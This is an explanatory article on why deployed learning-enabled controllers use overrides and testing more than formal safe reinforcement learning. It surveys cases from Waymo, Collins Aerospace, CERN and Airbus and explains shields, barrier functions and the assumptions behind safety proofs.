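# Why fielded learning-enabled systems rely on overrides and testing instead of formal safe reinforcement learning

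## Two ways to assure a learned controller

A controller is a device or program that reads measurements from a physical system and chooses what the system does next, such as a thermostat or an aircraft's autopilot. Engineers call the system being controlled, such as a boiler, an aircraft or a robot arm, the plant. The two form a loop in which the controller acts, sensors measure the plant's response, and the controller acts again. Traditionally, engineers design the controller themselves from equations that describe the plant. A learned controller instead gets its behaviour from data or from trial and error. It is usually a neural network, a function with many numerical parameters that a training program adjusts. In reinforcement learning (RL), the trial-and-error kind, the program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that bring higher rewards.

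Engineers have to show that a learned controller is safe enough before it steers a car or runs a chemical plant. In formal safe reinforcement learning (RL), they write an exact statement of what must never happen (the specification) and a description of how the controlled system responds to actions (the plant model), then mathematically prove that the trained controller, acting on that model, meets the specification. The other way is to test the system thoroughly and add an override, a separate and usually simpler mechanism that replaces the controller's action whenever a monitored condition holds, for example when an aircraft is about to hit the ground.

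Researchers have published a lot on formal safe RL, but few practitioners use it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) described overrides as the emerging dominant approach to safety in real autonomous systems. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the process industries, RL controllers often beat conventional ones in simulation but "rarely reach production" where safety is critical. Formal safe RL is therefore rare partly because RL itself is rarely deployed.

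### How trial and error trains a controller

RL treats the controller's task as a Markov decision process (MDP). Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define one by a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), a reward r(s, a) and a discount factor γ. The transition probabilities give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. They depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there, which is what "Markov" means. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy π(a | s), RL's word for a controller, gives the probability of each action in each state, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

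J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard exercise as its example, in which a cart on a track has to swing a pole upright and balance it. The program can push the cart left, push it right, or not push it. The reward is highest when the pole is upright and turning slowly and the cart is near the middle of the track. During training, the program sometimes picks an action at random, since otherwise it might never find a better one. Performance fluctuates and sometimes gets worse before it settles.

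Nothing here forbids the cart from running off the track. Doing so ends the attempt and forfeits reward, so a well-trained policy will mostly avoid it, but this isn't guaranteed. Schoellig and colleagues' table of methods lists the guarantee for model-free RL, which never builds a model of the plant's dynamics, as "none intrinsic." Much of the appeal of model-free RL is that it doesn't need the transition probabilities, because it learns by acting, in a simulator or on the machine, and observing the results. A proof does need them, or at least bounds on them, so an engineer who wants one has to supply information that RL would otherwise let them skip.

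### If the model holds

Every formal guarantee for a physical system is a conditional claim that the specification holds if the model does. One example is the proof in *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) about a network trained to choose doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations and fail to cure at low ones. The network learned from synthetic examples of clinicians' dosing rather than by RL, but this doesn't affect the argument because the proof concerns the finished network.

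Their specification is that the concentration in the blood never exceeds a limit, C_safe. Their plant model treats the body as a single volume that clears the drug at a rate proportional to its concentration. In this model each dose produces a rise, a peak and a decline, and the peak comes ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ) after the dose, where kₐ and kₑ are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug. Write c for the concentration at the moment of decision, f(c) for the dose the network picks, and peak(f(c)) for the highest concentration that this dose would cause on its own. The network then has to satisfy

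c + peak(f(c)) ≤ C_safe, for every c ≤ C_safe.

If the network satisfies the inequality, a patient who is under the limit at one dose stays under it until the next. The same reasoning applies at each later dose, so the patient stays under the limit for any number of doses. An automated solver checks that the network satisfies the inequality. A proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument, confirms that satisfying it is enough to keep the patient under the limit.

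The theorem is strong because it holds for all time and does not rest on a sample of test patients. It also assumes that the patient starts below the limit, that each dose has time to peak before the next, and that a real body behaves like one well-mixed volume. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that more accurate models of vancomycin exist, but they chose a simple one to keep the proof tractable. Hobbs and colleagues note that real systems in general deviate from their models, and that a significant deviation invalidates the guarantee. An engineer can allow for some error by proving the result for every plant within a stated distance of the model. This makes the condition easier to meet, but the real system must still lie within that distance.

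### Average limits and hard limits

"Safe RL" is a wider label than formal safe RL, and much of what carries it proves nothing about any particular run. The commonest formulation adds a cost to the MDP, such as one unit for each entry into a dangerous state, and asks for the highest reward subject to a ceiling d on the expected total cost:

maximise J(π) subject to E[ c(s₀, a₀) + γ c(s₁, a₁) + … ] ≤ d

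Lagrangian training, the usual method, penalizes cost and raises the penalty while the policy exceeds a cost ceiling. The ceiling applies to the average over runs. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, give a small example with a ceiling of 0.5, in which the best permitted policy chooses between a safe and a risky action with equal probability. Its expected cost is exactly 0.5, so it complies, even though a run that takes the risky action can exceed the ceiling. They add that Lagrangian training doesn't formally guarantee that even the average stays within the ceiling, either during learning or for the final policy.

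A constraint on an average still allows individual failures. A policy that keeps a car's expected collisions below one in ten thousand trips meets its constraint even if the car crashes on a particular trip. Some hazards therefore require a hard constraint, a limit that must hold at every time step. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot arm, where a single excessive torque can ruin the motors.

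Three other families of methods aim at hard limits. One is the shield, an override that engineers compute in advance from a plant model and a specification. It can sit before the learner and offer only safe actions, or after it and overwrite unsafe ones (*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, 2017). Within the model, a classical shield keeps the system out of bad states altogether. Other shields tolerate a little risk, but Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that the standard kind evaluates each action separately and can let permitted risks add up to more than the overall limit.

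A barrier function gives each state a number that is zero or more inside the safe region, and a filter limits how fast an action may lower that number towards zero. Schoellig and colleagues put such a filter on their cart to confine it to part of the track. The learner stayed within the bounds and reached high scores in fewer attempts than without the filter, so the safety constraint did not reduce performance, at least on this toy problem.

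Neural network verification examines a trained network without changing how it is trained. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) defines the problem as checking whether the output satisfies a condition Q for every input that satisfies a condition P. A tool either finds a counterexample or shows that there is none. This is an open-loop property, meaning that it concerns a single pass through the network. The requirement that a patient never exceed the safe concentration is a closed-loop property, because it depends on how the network and plant act on each other over time. Sirman and colleagues therefore needed a second proof in addition to the check on their network.

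### Which part carries the proof

Testing can also yield a statistical guarantee. Jang and colleagues test a trained policy under simulated stresses and return one of three verdicts: deploy, do not deploy, or abstain and leave the process to a conventional controller. They count a policy as unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of scenarios, and their method bounds the probability of deploying an unsafe policy at 10%. On a simulated paper mill and a standard chemical-plant benchmark, the measured rate of wrong approvals was 4.4%, against 8.6% for the best rival method. The bound assumes that operating conditions resemble the tested mix of 70% normal and 30% stressed, and that new policies resemble those used to calibrate the method.

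An override, by contrast, does not depend on the controller being good. Hobbs and colleagues recount how, in May 2016, one took over from an unconscious student pilot and pulled an F-16 out of a dive. An override can supervise a neural network in the same way, and it can also be proved safe. Hobbs and colleagues call an override "assured" when its output is always verifiably safe, which makes the whole system safe whatever the main controller does, again provided that the model is right. Proving an override safe is generally easier than proving the controller safe, because the override has no performance goals to complicate the analysis. Retraining the network also does not require a new proof.

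The two approaches overlap, since a shield belongs to formal safe RL and is also an override. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center describe another hybrid. They compress a very large table of collision-avoidance advice into a neural network, compare the two at every grid point, and store each point where the network errs in a small table that the system consults first. In their best designs, the network gets at least 97% of the points right. The small table corrects the rest, so the network and small table together match the original table exactly on the grid, but the comparison does not cover inputs between grid points.

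For a system in service, it therefore matters which part, if any, has a proof (the network, the override, or the whole loop with its plant model) and what that part depends on, not just whether the assurance is formal. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in machines that act in the physical world, notes that a safety filter needs fresh estimates of the system's state, an available corrective action, and a fallback for when its calculation fails.

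### The reasons people give

Researchers and engineers give several reasons for leaving the learned part without a proof, and different kinds of evidence bear on each.

- Certification rules do not fit. Aviation standards prescribe a staged, heavily documented process, and Christensen and colleagues describe a mismatch with the repeated cycles of data and retraining in machine learning. Regulatory documents are the direct evidence. They show what an applicant must deliver, but not how an authority would treat an applicant who arrived with a proof.
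- Models are costly to build and break easily. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, point to modelling languages that many RL practitioners do not know, and to the skill it takes to strip a model down without losing what matters for safety. For a shield in automated parking, Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, had to model the car in discrete steps and give adults, children and elderly people different walking speeds. Theory can establish what a proof needs; it takes case studies to find out what supplying it costs.
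- Assessors cannot easily read the proofs. This is a claim about people, and user studies can test it. Cano Córdoba makes a related complaint about learned systems themselves, which are hard to audit or to justify in a legal setting.
- There is no specification to prove. Nobody has an exact definition, in pixel values, of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. The evidence here is mostly argument about what such a definition would have to contain.
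- The networks are too large. Christensen and colleagues report that the cost of an early exact method grows exponentially with network size, and cite a comparison in which no tool was both complete and scalable. Benchmarks measure this well, but the results date quickly.
- Hard limits cost too much performance. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) warns that they can become overly conservative, or impossible to satisfy at all. Experiments can put a figure on the loss for a given task.
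- An override is good enough, and it survives software updates. Observation of fielded systems shows what engineers chose. For why they chose it one has to ask them, and surveys and interviews record what people believe or are willing to say.

Many of these explanations come from researchers proposing a remedy. Jang and colleagues blame the lack of a principled test for deployment and present one, while Pranger and Könighofer blame the lack of usable tools and present a software library. They may well be right, but a diagnosis in the introduction to a new method is weak evidence of why industry has not adopted formal safe RL. Pranger and Könighofer also note that shields are uncommon in RL research, which is more telling because it does not depend on their remedy. In 2025, eight years after shields entered RL, Cano Córdoba's thesis described its experiments as the first use of shields for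 collision avoidance in realistic driving simulators. Simulations need no regulatory approval, so certification rules cannot fully explain why shields are rare.

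## What fielded systems actually use

Learned components vary widely in how close they are to everyday use. Waymo's driverless taxis had covered more than 200 million miles by August 2026, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Mankowitz et al., 2022) describes an RL controller that ran the cooling at two real sites. Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, flew a Boeing neural network that steers an aircraft away from others. Cofer (2023), a Collins engineer, reported what a verification tool found in the network.

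Engineers tried to prove something about the network itself in two further cases, though neither network had entered service when they described it. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, designed one to run the cooling towers of its Large Hadron Collider, and Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues (2023) tried to verify it in *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code*. *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022) covers the other, an Airbus network that estimates how much runway an aircraft needs to stop. It is not a controller, because it takes no action.

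| System and stage | Learned part | RL? | What can overrule it | Testing | Proof about the learned part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's taxis, in public service | Perception and driving decisions | Yes, among other methods | A separate AI-based layer that checks every planned path | Simulation, closed courses, public roads | None published |
| The cooling controller of Mankowitz and colleagues, live experiments | Targets for the existing controls to follow | Yes | The existing controls | Trials at two sites | None published |
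| The collision-avoidance network described by Cofer, flight demonstration | Turns away from other aircraft | Yes | A formally verified monitor with a backup planner | Flight demonstration | One expected behaviour confirmed, one violation found |
| The cooling-tower network of Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, not deployed | Operating mode and fan speed | No, it imitates another controller | None described | All 273,921 input combinations | Six properties checked, violations found |
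| The braking-distance network of Ducoffe, case study | Stopping distance | No | None described | 181,000 test samples | Guarantees against under-estimation, at a large cost in accuracy |

Less has been publicly proved about the networks closer to daily use, though five systems are too few to establish a trend. None of the five is a learned controller in service with a published proof of its own behaviour. RL has also controlled stratospheric balloons, the plasma in a fusion experiment, and four-legged robots on rough ground. Engineers trained those controllers in simulation and then tried them on the real machines.

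### Cars and cooling plants

Waymo uses RL in a simulator where the surrounding traffic reacts to the car. Replaying recorded traffic would work less well, because the other cars would not respond when the simulated car braked or swerved. A second AI system, which Waymo calls the Critic, searches real and simulated trips for bad driving, and engineers retrain the models on what it finds. The simulated trips total tens of billions of miles.

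On the road, a separate safety layer in Waymo's vehicles checks each path that the driving software proposes and blocks any that would break physical limits or traffic laws or risk a collision. This layer is an override, but it isn't small or simple enough to be easy to prove correct. Waymo describes it as AI-based and lists RL among its techniques, without specifying which checks are fixed rules and which are learned. The company also calls it a "hard backstop," which describes how the layer responds to a violation it detects and doesn't imply that it detects every violation.

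Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) promises safety that is "proven, not just promised." The means it describes are the driving software, the simulator and the Critic, which provide a great deal of empirical evidence but no formal proof.

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes twelve acceptance criteria that the company applies before any major change, such as a safety-relevant software update, a new city or a new type of vehicle. This approach suits a system that changes all the time. Engineers would have to redo both proofs and tests after retraining a network, but they can rerun a test procedure with little new thought.

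In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argued against relying on the learned part alone because even the best AI models still hallucinate. He was arguing against rivals who use a single network for everything from sensors to steering. Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument, because those rivals hope better AI will let them skip much of Waymo's 15 years of work.

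The cooling controller has far less authority. It recommends set-points, or target values, to the existing controls and never replaces them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how the controller rules out unsafe actions and, apart from occasional exploration, picks the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use. If no safe action remains, the existing controls take over. Energy use fell by about 9% on a university campus and 13% in a mixed-use commercial building.

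Mankowitz and colleagues name constraint satisfaction as one of their challenges, so keeping the cooling system within safety limits did take work. But the site already had a control system that its operators trusted, and switching back to it sacrifices little beyond some energy savings. A car on a motorway has no older automatic driver to switch to, so its fallback is much harder to design. Even so, neither the cooling project nor the driving project has published a proof about its network.

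### An aircraft that flew with a verified override

Collins Aerospace explained why it used overrides in its 2020 slides, *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems*. Nothing in a network's code traces back to a written requirement, so an engineer cannot rule out unintended behaviour by reading the code. The usual measure of how much code the tests exercise does not help either. Engineers also could not yet rely on formal methods. Collins accepted that the network might behave in unintended ways and put monitors around it to keep that behaviour from affecting safety.

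The company first built a demonstration around a network for taxiing aircraft. Cofer's *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* describes how the demonstration combines several monitors with a formally analysed architecture, and reports that the system stayed safe even when the network had defects. The collision-avoidance system came next, and the conference talk *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns* presents results from its flight demonstration.

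Its override is the best example of formal proof being used in a learned system that flies. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) summarise the design in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*. A monitor evaluates the collision-avoidance system's flight plan and contains a backup planner. A decision component then selects a safe plan by following a table of safety rules. The engineers generated this component's code from a formal specification and proved each step correct. They also used an automated solver to check the monitor against safety properties.

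The network did less well. Cofer's colleagues examined it with Marabou, a neural network verification tool, and found that it always turned away, as it should, when another aircraft was flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. It did not turn away when an aircraft was approaching at the minimum distance. Cofer lists this as unintended behaviour and asks how to improve the RL results.

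This is close to what formal safe RL promises, except that the case for flying relied on proof about the override. The engineers also used verification tools on the network, but because the case did not rest on it, a flaw there could be fixed in the next round of training and did not have to ground the aircraft. The system was a demonstrator, so it does not show that an authority would accept the same argument for an airliner.

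Researchers have analyzed other aircraft networks in similar ways, but without a comparable flight. Kouvaros and colleagues studied a neural controller that assists landings at airports without control towers. Their tool identified conditions under which small input changes could not disrupt the network's output, and otherwise produced counterexamples.

### CERN's cooling towers

The cooling towers at CERN have to keep water within strict temperature limits while using as little energy as possible. Model predictive control does this well. It uses a model of the plant to predict what will happen over the next stretch of time, chooses the best plan, carries out the first step and then plans again. But the calculation needs more memory and processing power than is available on a programmable logic controller (PLC), the kind of rugged, simple computer that runs much industrial equipment. So CERN's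 engineers trained a small neural network to imitate the predictive controller. It has four hidden layers of eight neurons, takes in three temperatures, and outputs a fan speed and one of three operating modes.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues checked six kinds of property. For some, they looked for examples showing that the network could reach every mode and every range of fan speeds. Others were rules the network must follow, such as running the fan at between 60% and 100% of full speed in ventilation mode. The network broke this rule and another that required it to stay in ventilation mode when all the temperatures rise. The team replayed counterexamples in a simulator of the actual PLC and confirmed the fan-speed fault.

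PLCverif, CERN's tool for checking PLC programs, could express all six properties but took 2,469 seconds on the fan-speed rule alone. A specialised network verifier, nnenum, took under a second where it worked. However, it accepted only one output at a time, so the team had to split the network in two and could not use nnenum for rules that involve both mode and fan speed. It also could not handle the network's final layer. Two other leading verifiers failed because of compatibility and reproducibility problems.

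The team then tested every combination of inputs, with temperatures limited to realistic ranges and rounded to one decimal place. Checking all 273,921 combinations against every property took 288 seconds. For inputs on that grid, an exhaustive test is as conclusive as a proof. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues point out that such testing would soon become impossible with more inputs or finer steps, so this result doesn't generalise far. But in this industrial case, ordinary testing was a serious alternative to formal verification, even for establishing conclusively whether the properties held.

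Nobody had checked whether the water stays within its temperature limits, which is the property that matters most. This is a closed-loop property, and the team left such properties for future work. They also described the network as preliminary. In their slides, *Functional Safety, Formal methods and Neural Networks at BE-ICS*, Fink and Fernández Adiego (2023) state that it was not yet deployed.

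Two years later, Fink, Adiego and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, still listed concrete case studies as future work. They found no single verification method that covered all of CERN's uses, which range from aligning equipment in the collider to steering particle beams with RL. They also noted that the functional safety standard for the process industry does not consider neural networks in safety instrumented systems, which step in when a process becomes dangerous. This is an obstacle to using a network for protection, but less clearly an obstacle to using one only to regulate a fan.

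CERN's engineers already use PLCverif on conventional safety-critical programs, so unfamiliarity with formal methods cannot be the explanation there. They lacked a network that passed verification and a tool that was both fast and able to express all six properties.

### Airbus's braking-distance network

An aircraft that can estimate its braking distance can warn its crew when it is about to run off the end of the runway. The authorities have validated Airbus's physics models of braking distance, but these are too computationally demanding to run on board. A neural network, called a surrogate, can stand in for one of them. Overestimating the distance may cause a needless warning, but underestimating it can hide a real danger. Ducoffe therefore treats safety as a requirement that the network never estimates a shorter distance than the physics model it replaces.

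Ordinary training produced an accurate network, but its estimate was too short about 55% of the time. One remedy is to add a fixed amount to every estimate, large enough that none is too short on a set of calibration data. Combined with a training method designed for it, this remedy provably limits the chance of an estimate that is too short to at most 0.04%, with near-total statistical confidence. It also raised the mean squared error from about 5 to 94. The guarantee covers only inputs drawn from the same distribution as the calibration data, and it allows for rare failures.

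A second approach aims at a guarantee for every input. It trains the network on points chosen to lie above the reference model, and relies on braking distance rising steadily with quantities such as speed. In Ducoffe's results, the root mean square error was 3.3 for an ordinary network and 445.7 for the guaranteed one. A network that overestimates this much might raise so many false alarms that pilots ignore it. The figures come from one dataset and an early method, but they help quantify the complaint that hard guarantees reduce performance too much.

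Airbus also wanted to know whether the network's estimate always rises when an input such as speed rises. A solver on a laptop analysed this in less than ten hours. In *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning*, Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues (2024) calculate upper and lower bounds on how much of the input space breaks this rule, rather than only checking whether it is ever broken. They expect that regulations may one day make this kind of formal check mandatory. If so, certification could push the industry towards proofs, at least for small networks with simple properties.

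Airbus also had experience to draw on, since it already applies formal verification to critical embedded software. Ducoffe lists mostly practical obstacles: bugs in the available solvers, file format problems, and the many properties engineers had to check. The tools also analysed the network as data scientists write it, which did not guarantee that a proved property would still hold on the aircraft's computer. PLCverif avoids this problem by checking the code that the PLC will run, but it was the slowest tool in the CERN comparison.

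In the published work, the braking-distance network is still a case study. Urban's *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* used it as the running example in a tutorial at Airbus. Two other Airbus projects are at a similar stage. In one of them, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), from Airbus and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, suggest that formally verifying a network for aircraft taxiing could partially meet the need for certification.

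The other project predicts stress in an aircraft's structure from the loads on it, to help plan maintenance. Ducoffe calls these networks research prototypes in *Robustness Verification* (2024). For about 45% of 1,000 test points, a small change in the loads could push the predicted stress outside its allowed range. Her team looked for such cases first with adversarial attacks, which are quick searches for an input that makes a network fail, and then with formal tools. The attacks found all of these failures, so the formal tools were needed only to confirm that the remaining points were safe. An engineer who mainly wants to find faults can therefore find many of them without a proof.

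### How much of the research reaches the field

Individual cases could be unrepresentative, but Newcomb and Ochoa searched the literature systematically. From 916 search results, they selected 46 studies, published between 2020 and mid-2025, that apply formal methods to machine learning in safety-critical settings. Only a minority concern RL. They classify five studies under RL policies, two under multi-agent RL, and one under RL for 6G mobile networks, although some of the neural controllers in the other studies were also trained with RL.

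They found that many evaluations used small, specialised benchmarks and had no real-world validation. The networks were small or medium-sized. Nearly all the studies applied formal methods to a finished network, and only two used them during training. The studies included little discussion of how the methods would fit into the software that practitioners use to build and deploy models. Only seven of the 46 explicitly discussed their own limitations, and another six did so in part, which makes it hard to judge from the papers how close a method is to practical use.

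Interest does not seem to be growing quickly, with 16 studies in 2023, five in 2024 and eight in the first half of 2025. The 46 studies include the collision-avoidance system from Collins, so at least one system from this field has flown. Newcomb and Ochoa classify the system as run-time verification.

The review covers four digital libraries and excludes company reports and papers without peer review. It includes only studies that explicitly mention formal methods or formal verification, and its search terms also require words such as "testing". It would therefore miss a manufacturer that verified a network but described the work only in its certification file. The review is good evidence that published methods seldom reach a real-world trial, but weaker evidence about what companies do privately.

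### What companies keep to themselves

Public accounts of commercial systems are selective. Waymo described its architecture in December 2025, and *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) reported that the company had revealed "a little more of its secret sauce" after deadly incidents involving pets. Waymo was trying to win trust, so its description may not cover every internal check.

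Outsiders sometimes cannot tell whether a fielded system uses RL. Google's data-centre cooling is often cited as an example of RL in industry, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count it until a public primary source shows that the controller used RL rather than predictive control. In such cases, outsiders have little chance of finding out which properties of the system anyone has proved.

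A company's silence about formal proofs is still some evidence that it has none. Waymo wants the public to believe that its cars are demonstrably safe, so it would have good reason to advertise a mathematical proof about its driving network. It has published a lot about testing and nothing about such a proof, so there probably isn't one. This inference is weaker for a chemical plant or a military supplier, which may have no reason to publicise its safety work and good reasons to keep it private.

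Failed attempts at formal verification are even harder to see. CERN published the faults in its network because the work was research, but a company that spent a year trying to verify a controller and gave up would have little to gain from saying so. Its product would have an override and a long record of tests, just like one from a company that never considered a proof. We therefore can't tell from finished systems whether formal methods are missing because they aren't feasible or because they seem unnecessary.

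## What a safe reinforcement learning proof assumes

Each formal method depends on inputs that an engineer must supply before a proof can begin. Shields and barrier functions mainly need an accurate plant model, and since late 2025 several research groups have tried to relax this requirement.

### Computing a shield

The overview article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains the method with a drone that has to deliver a package without flying into a building. The model divides the city into a grid. Each cell is a state, the actions are moves north, east, south and west, and wind sometimes blows the drone into a cell it did not aim for. An engineer supplies the probability of each outcome of each action, and a program then does the following:

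1. It marks the unsafe states, which here are the cells that contain buildings.
2. For each state and action, it finds the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of moves.
3. It blocks every action for which that probability is above a threshold ε.

Step 2 works backwards from the last move. Write R(s, k) for the lowest achievable risk in state s with k moves left. R is 1 in every unsafe state, and 0 in every other state once no moves are left. Otherwise

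R(s, k) = minimum over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · R(s′, k − 1),

where the sum runs over the states s′ that action a may lead to. The sum for a single action is the figure that the program compares with ε. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of states, actions and moves. It needs a limited horizon, such as the drone's battery life, because even a very unlikely accident becomes almost certain over unlimited time. The shield also needs a fallback, such as landing, for states in which every action is above the threshold.

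Engineers who do not know the probabilities can treat the wind as an opponent that always picks the worst outcome. The program then marks as unsafe every state from which the opponent can force a crash, and repeats this until it finds no more. In one demonstration, engineers modeled a second drone as trying to cause a collision. The shielded learner never crashed, and it learned to deliver packages in a fraction of the time an unshielded learner needed. The proof covers only the moves the model allows the opponent, so it would not apply if the second drone could cross two cells in one move.

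The risk calculation in step 2 also assumes that the drone will behave as safely as possible after the move, so permitted risks can add up. Suppose that each move along a wall has a 5% risk of a crash, and that the drone can always turn away afterwards. With ε = 0.05, the shield permits every such move, and a drone that follows the wall for 20 moves crashes with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An early method, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), compares each action with the safest one available instead of with a fixed limit, but it has the same weakness. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead adds a number to each state to record how much risk the controller may still take.

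Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can enforce a limit on total risk without restricting some controllers that are already safe. In their example, the system enters one of two branches at random, each with an action that leads to certain failure, and the limit on failure is 50%. A controller that takes the fatal action in only one branch is within the limit, while one that takes it in both always fails. A shield has information only about the branch the system enters, so it cannot distinguish these controllers. It has to forbid the fatal action in at least one branch, even for controllers that would have stayed within the limit.

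A shield will let a drone fly into a building that is missing from the map, and it cannot correct a camera that misidentifies what is ahead.

### Barrier functions and a braking car

For a plant that moves continuously, engineers often use a barrier function h instead. Its value h(x) in state x has to meet two conditions:

- h(x) ≥ 0 on the safe states and h(x) < 0 on the unsafe ones;
- in every safe state, some available action keeps dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x)).

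Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as a constant times h. h can fall quickly well inside the safe region but only slowly near the boundary. At the boundary, where h = 0, it cannot fall at all, so the system never leaves the safe region. A filter enforces this by replacing any action that breaks the second condition with a similar one that satisfies it.

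The filter needs the plant's equations of motion to calculate dh/dt, because they describe how an action changes the state. It also needs a measurement of the state and the limits of the motors or brakes. Someone also has to find h. Physics suggests a good choice for a simple vehicle, but no single method works for every plant. Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove stability, are closely related to h. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) criticizes some safe RL methods for assuming that a Lyapunov function is known, although one is hard to construct in practice.

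Take a car at speed v, a distance d from a stationary obstacle, with brakes that can slow it at a rate of up to b. It needs v²/2b metres to stop, so a natural choice is h = d − v²/2b, the distance to spare. If the car brakes at rate u, then h changes at the rate −v + vu/b. With α(h) equal to a constant α times h, the second condition becomes

u ≥ b(1 − αh/v).

At v = 20 m/s, with b = 8 m/s² and α = 1 per second, the filter lets the car coast when it has 20 m to spare. It requires braking at 4 m/s² when the car has 10 m to spare, and full braking when it has nothing to spare.

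This assumes that the brakes act at once. A real car carries on at full speed for a reaction time t before it slows, so it may proceed only if

d ≥ vt + v²/2b.

With t = 0.5 s, the car travels 35 m before it stops: 10 m before it starts to slow and 25 m while braking. An override that triggers braking with at least 35 m left provably prevents a collision, if b really is 8 m/s².

If the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 4 m/s², the car needs 10 + 50 = 60 m to stop. Starting from 35 m, it has 25 m left when the brakes take hold, and it reaches the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 4 × 25), or about 14 m/s. That is 51 km/h, with half of its original kinetic energy. Every step of the proof is still correct, but its assumption that the brakes achieve 8 m/s² is false. Smaller errors matter too, because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres. If b is 7 m/s² instead of 8, the car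 still hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s.

The engineer could assume b = 4 throughout. The rule would then be safe on this wet road, but on a dry one it would make the gap 25 m longer than needed. At 20 m/s, a lane of 5-metre cars carries 1,800 cars an hour with 35 m gaps and about 1,100 with 60 m gaps. On ice, b may be close to 1, which would require a 210 m gap. No single value of b is both safe everywhere and practical on a dry road, so the car has to estimate the road surface, and the proof depends on that estimate.

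### The size of the grid

The braking rule takes little computation because it uses a formula from physics. Without a formula, a program may have to work through a grid of states, whose size grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A grid for one vehicle might have 5 dimensions (two for position and one each for heading, speed and steering angle). With 100 values in each, it has 100⁵ = 10¹⁰ states. At one byte per state, the table takes up 10 gigabytes, which an ordinary computer can store. Adding a second vehicle with another 5 dimensions raises the count to 10²⁰ states and the table to 100 million terabytes. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the best methods can handle billions of states, so even the one-vehicle grid is near the limit.

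A coarser grid with 20 values per dimension has only 3.2 million states, so it takes less computation. But each cell then covers a range of speeds, and the shield has to use the highest. If a cell runs from 20 to 22 m/s, a car travelling at 20 m/s has to keep 41 m, the distance required at 22 m/s, instead of 35 m.

It is often better to leave out of the model whatever does not affect safety. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shield on a version of the game Pacman, in which the player collects coins while avoiding a ghost. The map has 28 free cells, so for each arrangement of player and ghost there are up to 2²⁸, or about 268 million, arrangements of coins. The coins do not affect whether the ghost catches the player, and without them the model has 4,624 states. In a chemical plant it is much harder to know which variables can be dropped, and an engineer who drops one that affects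 safety gets a valid proof about a model that does not match the plant.

Learning from experience does not avoid the growth either. Steier (2025) reports in the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that, if nothing else is known about the problem, the number of episodes needed to learn a nearly optimal policy grows in proportion to the number of states times the number of actions, and with the cube of the episode length. For 10¹⁰ states and 10 actions, the product of states and actions alone is 10¹¹. Known structure, such as dynamics that are linear in a few known features, can greatly reduce the number of episodes. However, Steier warns that applying such a result to the features inside an arbitrary neural network can produce misleading confidence. The engineer still has to know something about the plant's structure and check that it is true.

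### Who keeps the model up to date

A manufacturer's engineers could choose b for the braking rule and measure it on a test track. After the sale, b can change when owners fit cheaper tyres, garages replace brake pads or drivers carry heavy loads. The manufacturer can prove the theorem, but the theorem's assumption about b depends largely on things the manufacturer doesn't control. The manufacturer would have to monitor the brakes in service or set b low enough for a badly maintained car.

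Monitoring a proof's assumptions is hard. A car can compare the braking it commands with the braking it achieves, but most drivers rarely brake as hard as they can, so everyday driving seldom reveals the maximum braking that the proof depends on. Many other safety limits are also seldom reached, because an operator who regularly tested them would be running the plant close to danger.

A shield's proof still holds after the network is retrained, but not if the plant changes in a way the model doesn't cover. An RL team can retrain a model-free controller on new data without writing down what changed, but with a shield, someone has to revise the model and run the computation again. That person may not be the one who trains the network, and the company has to keep them available for as long as the product is in use.

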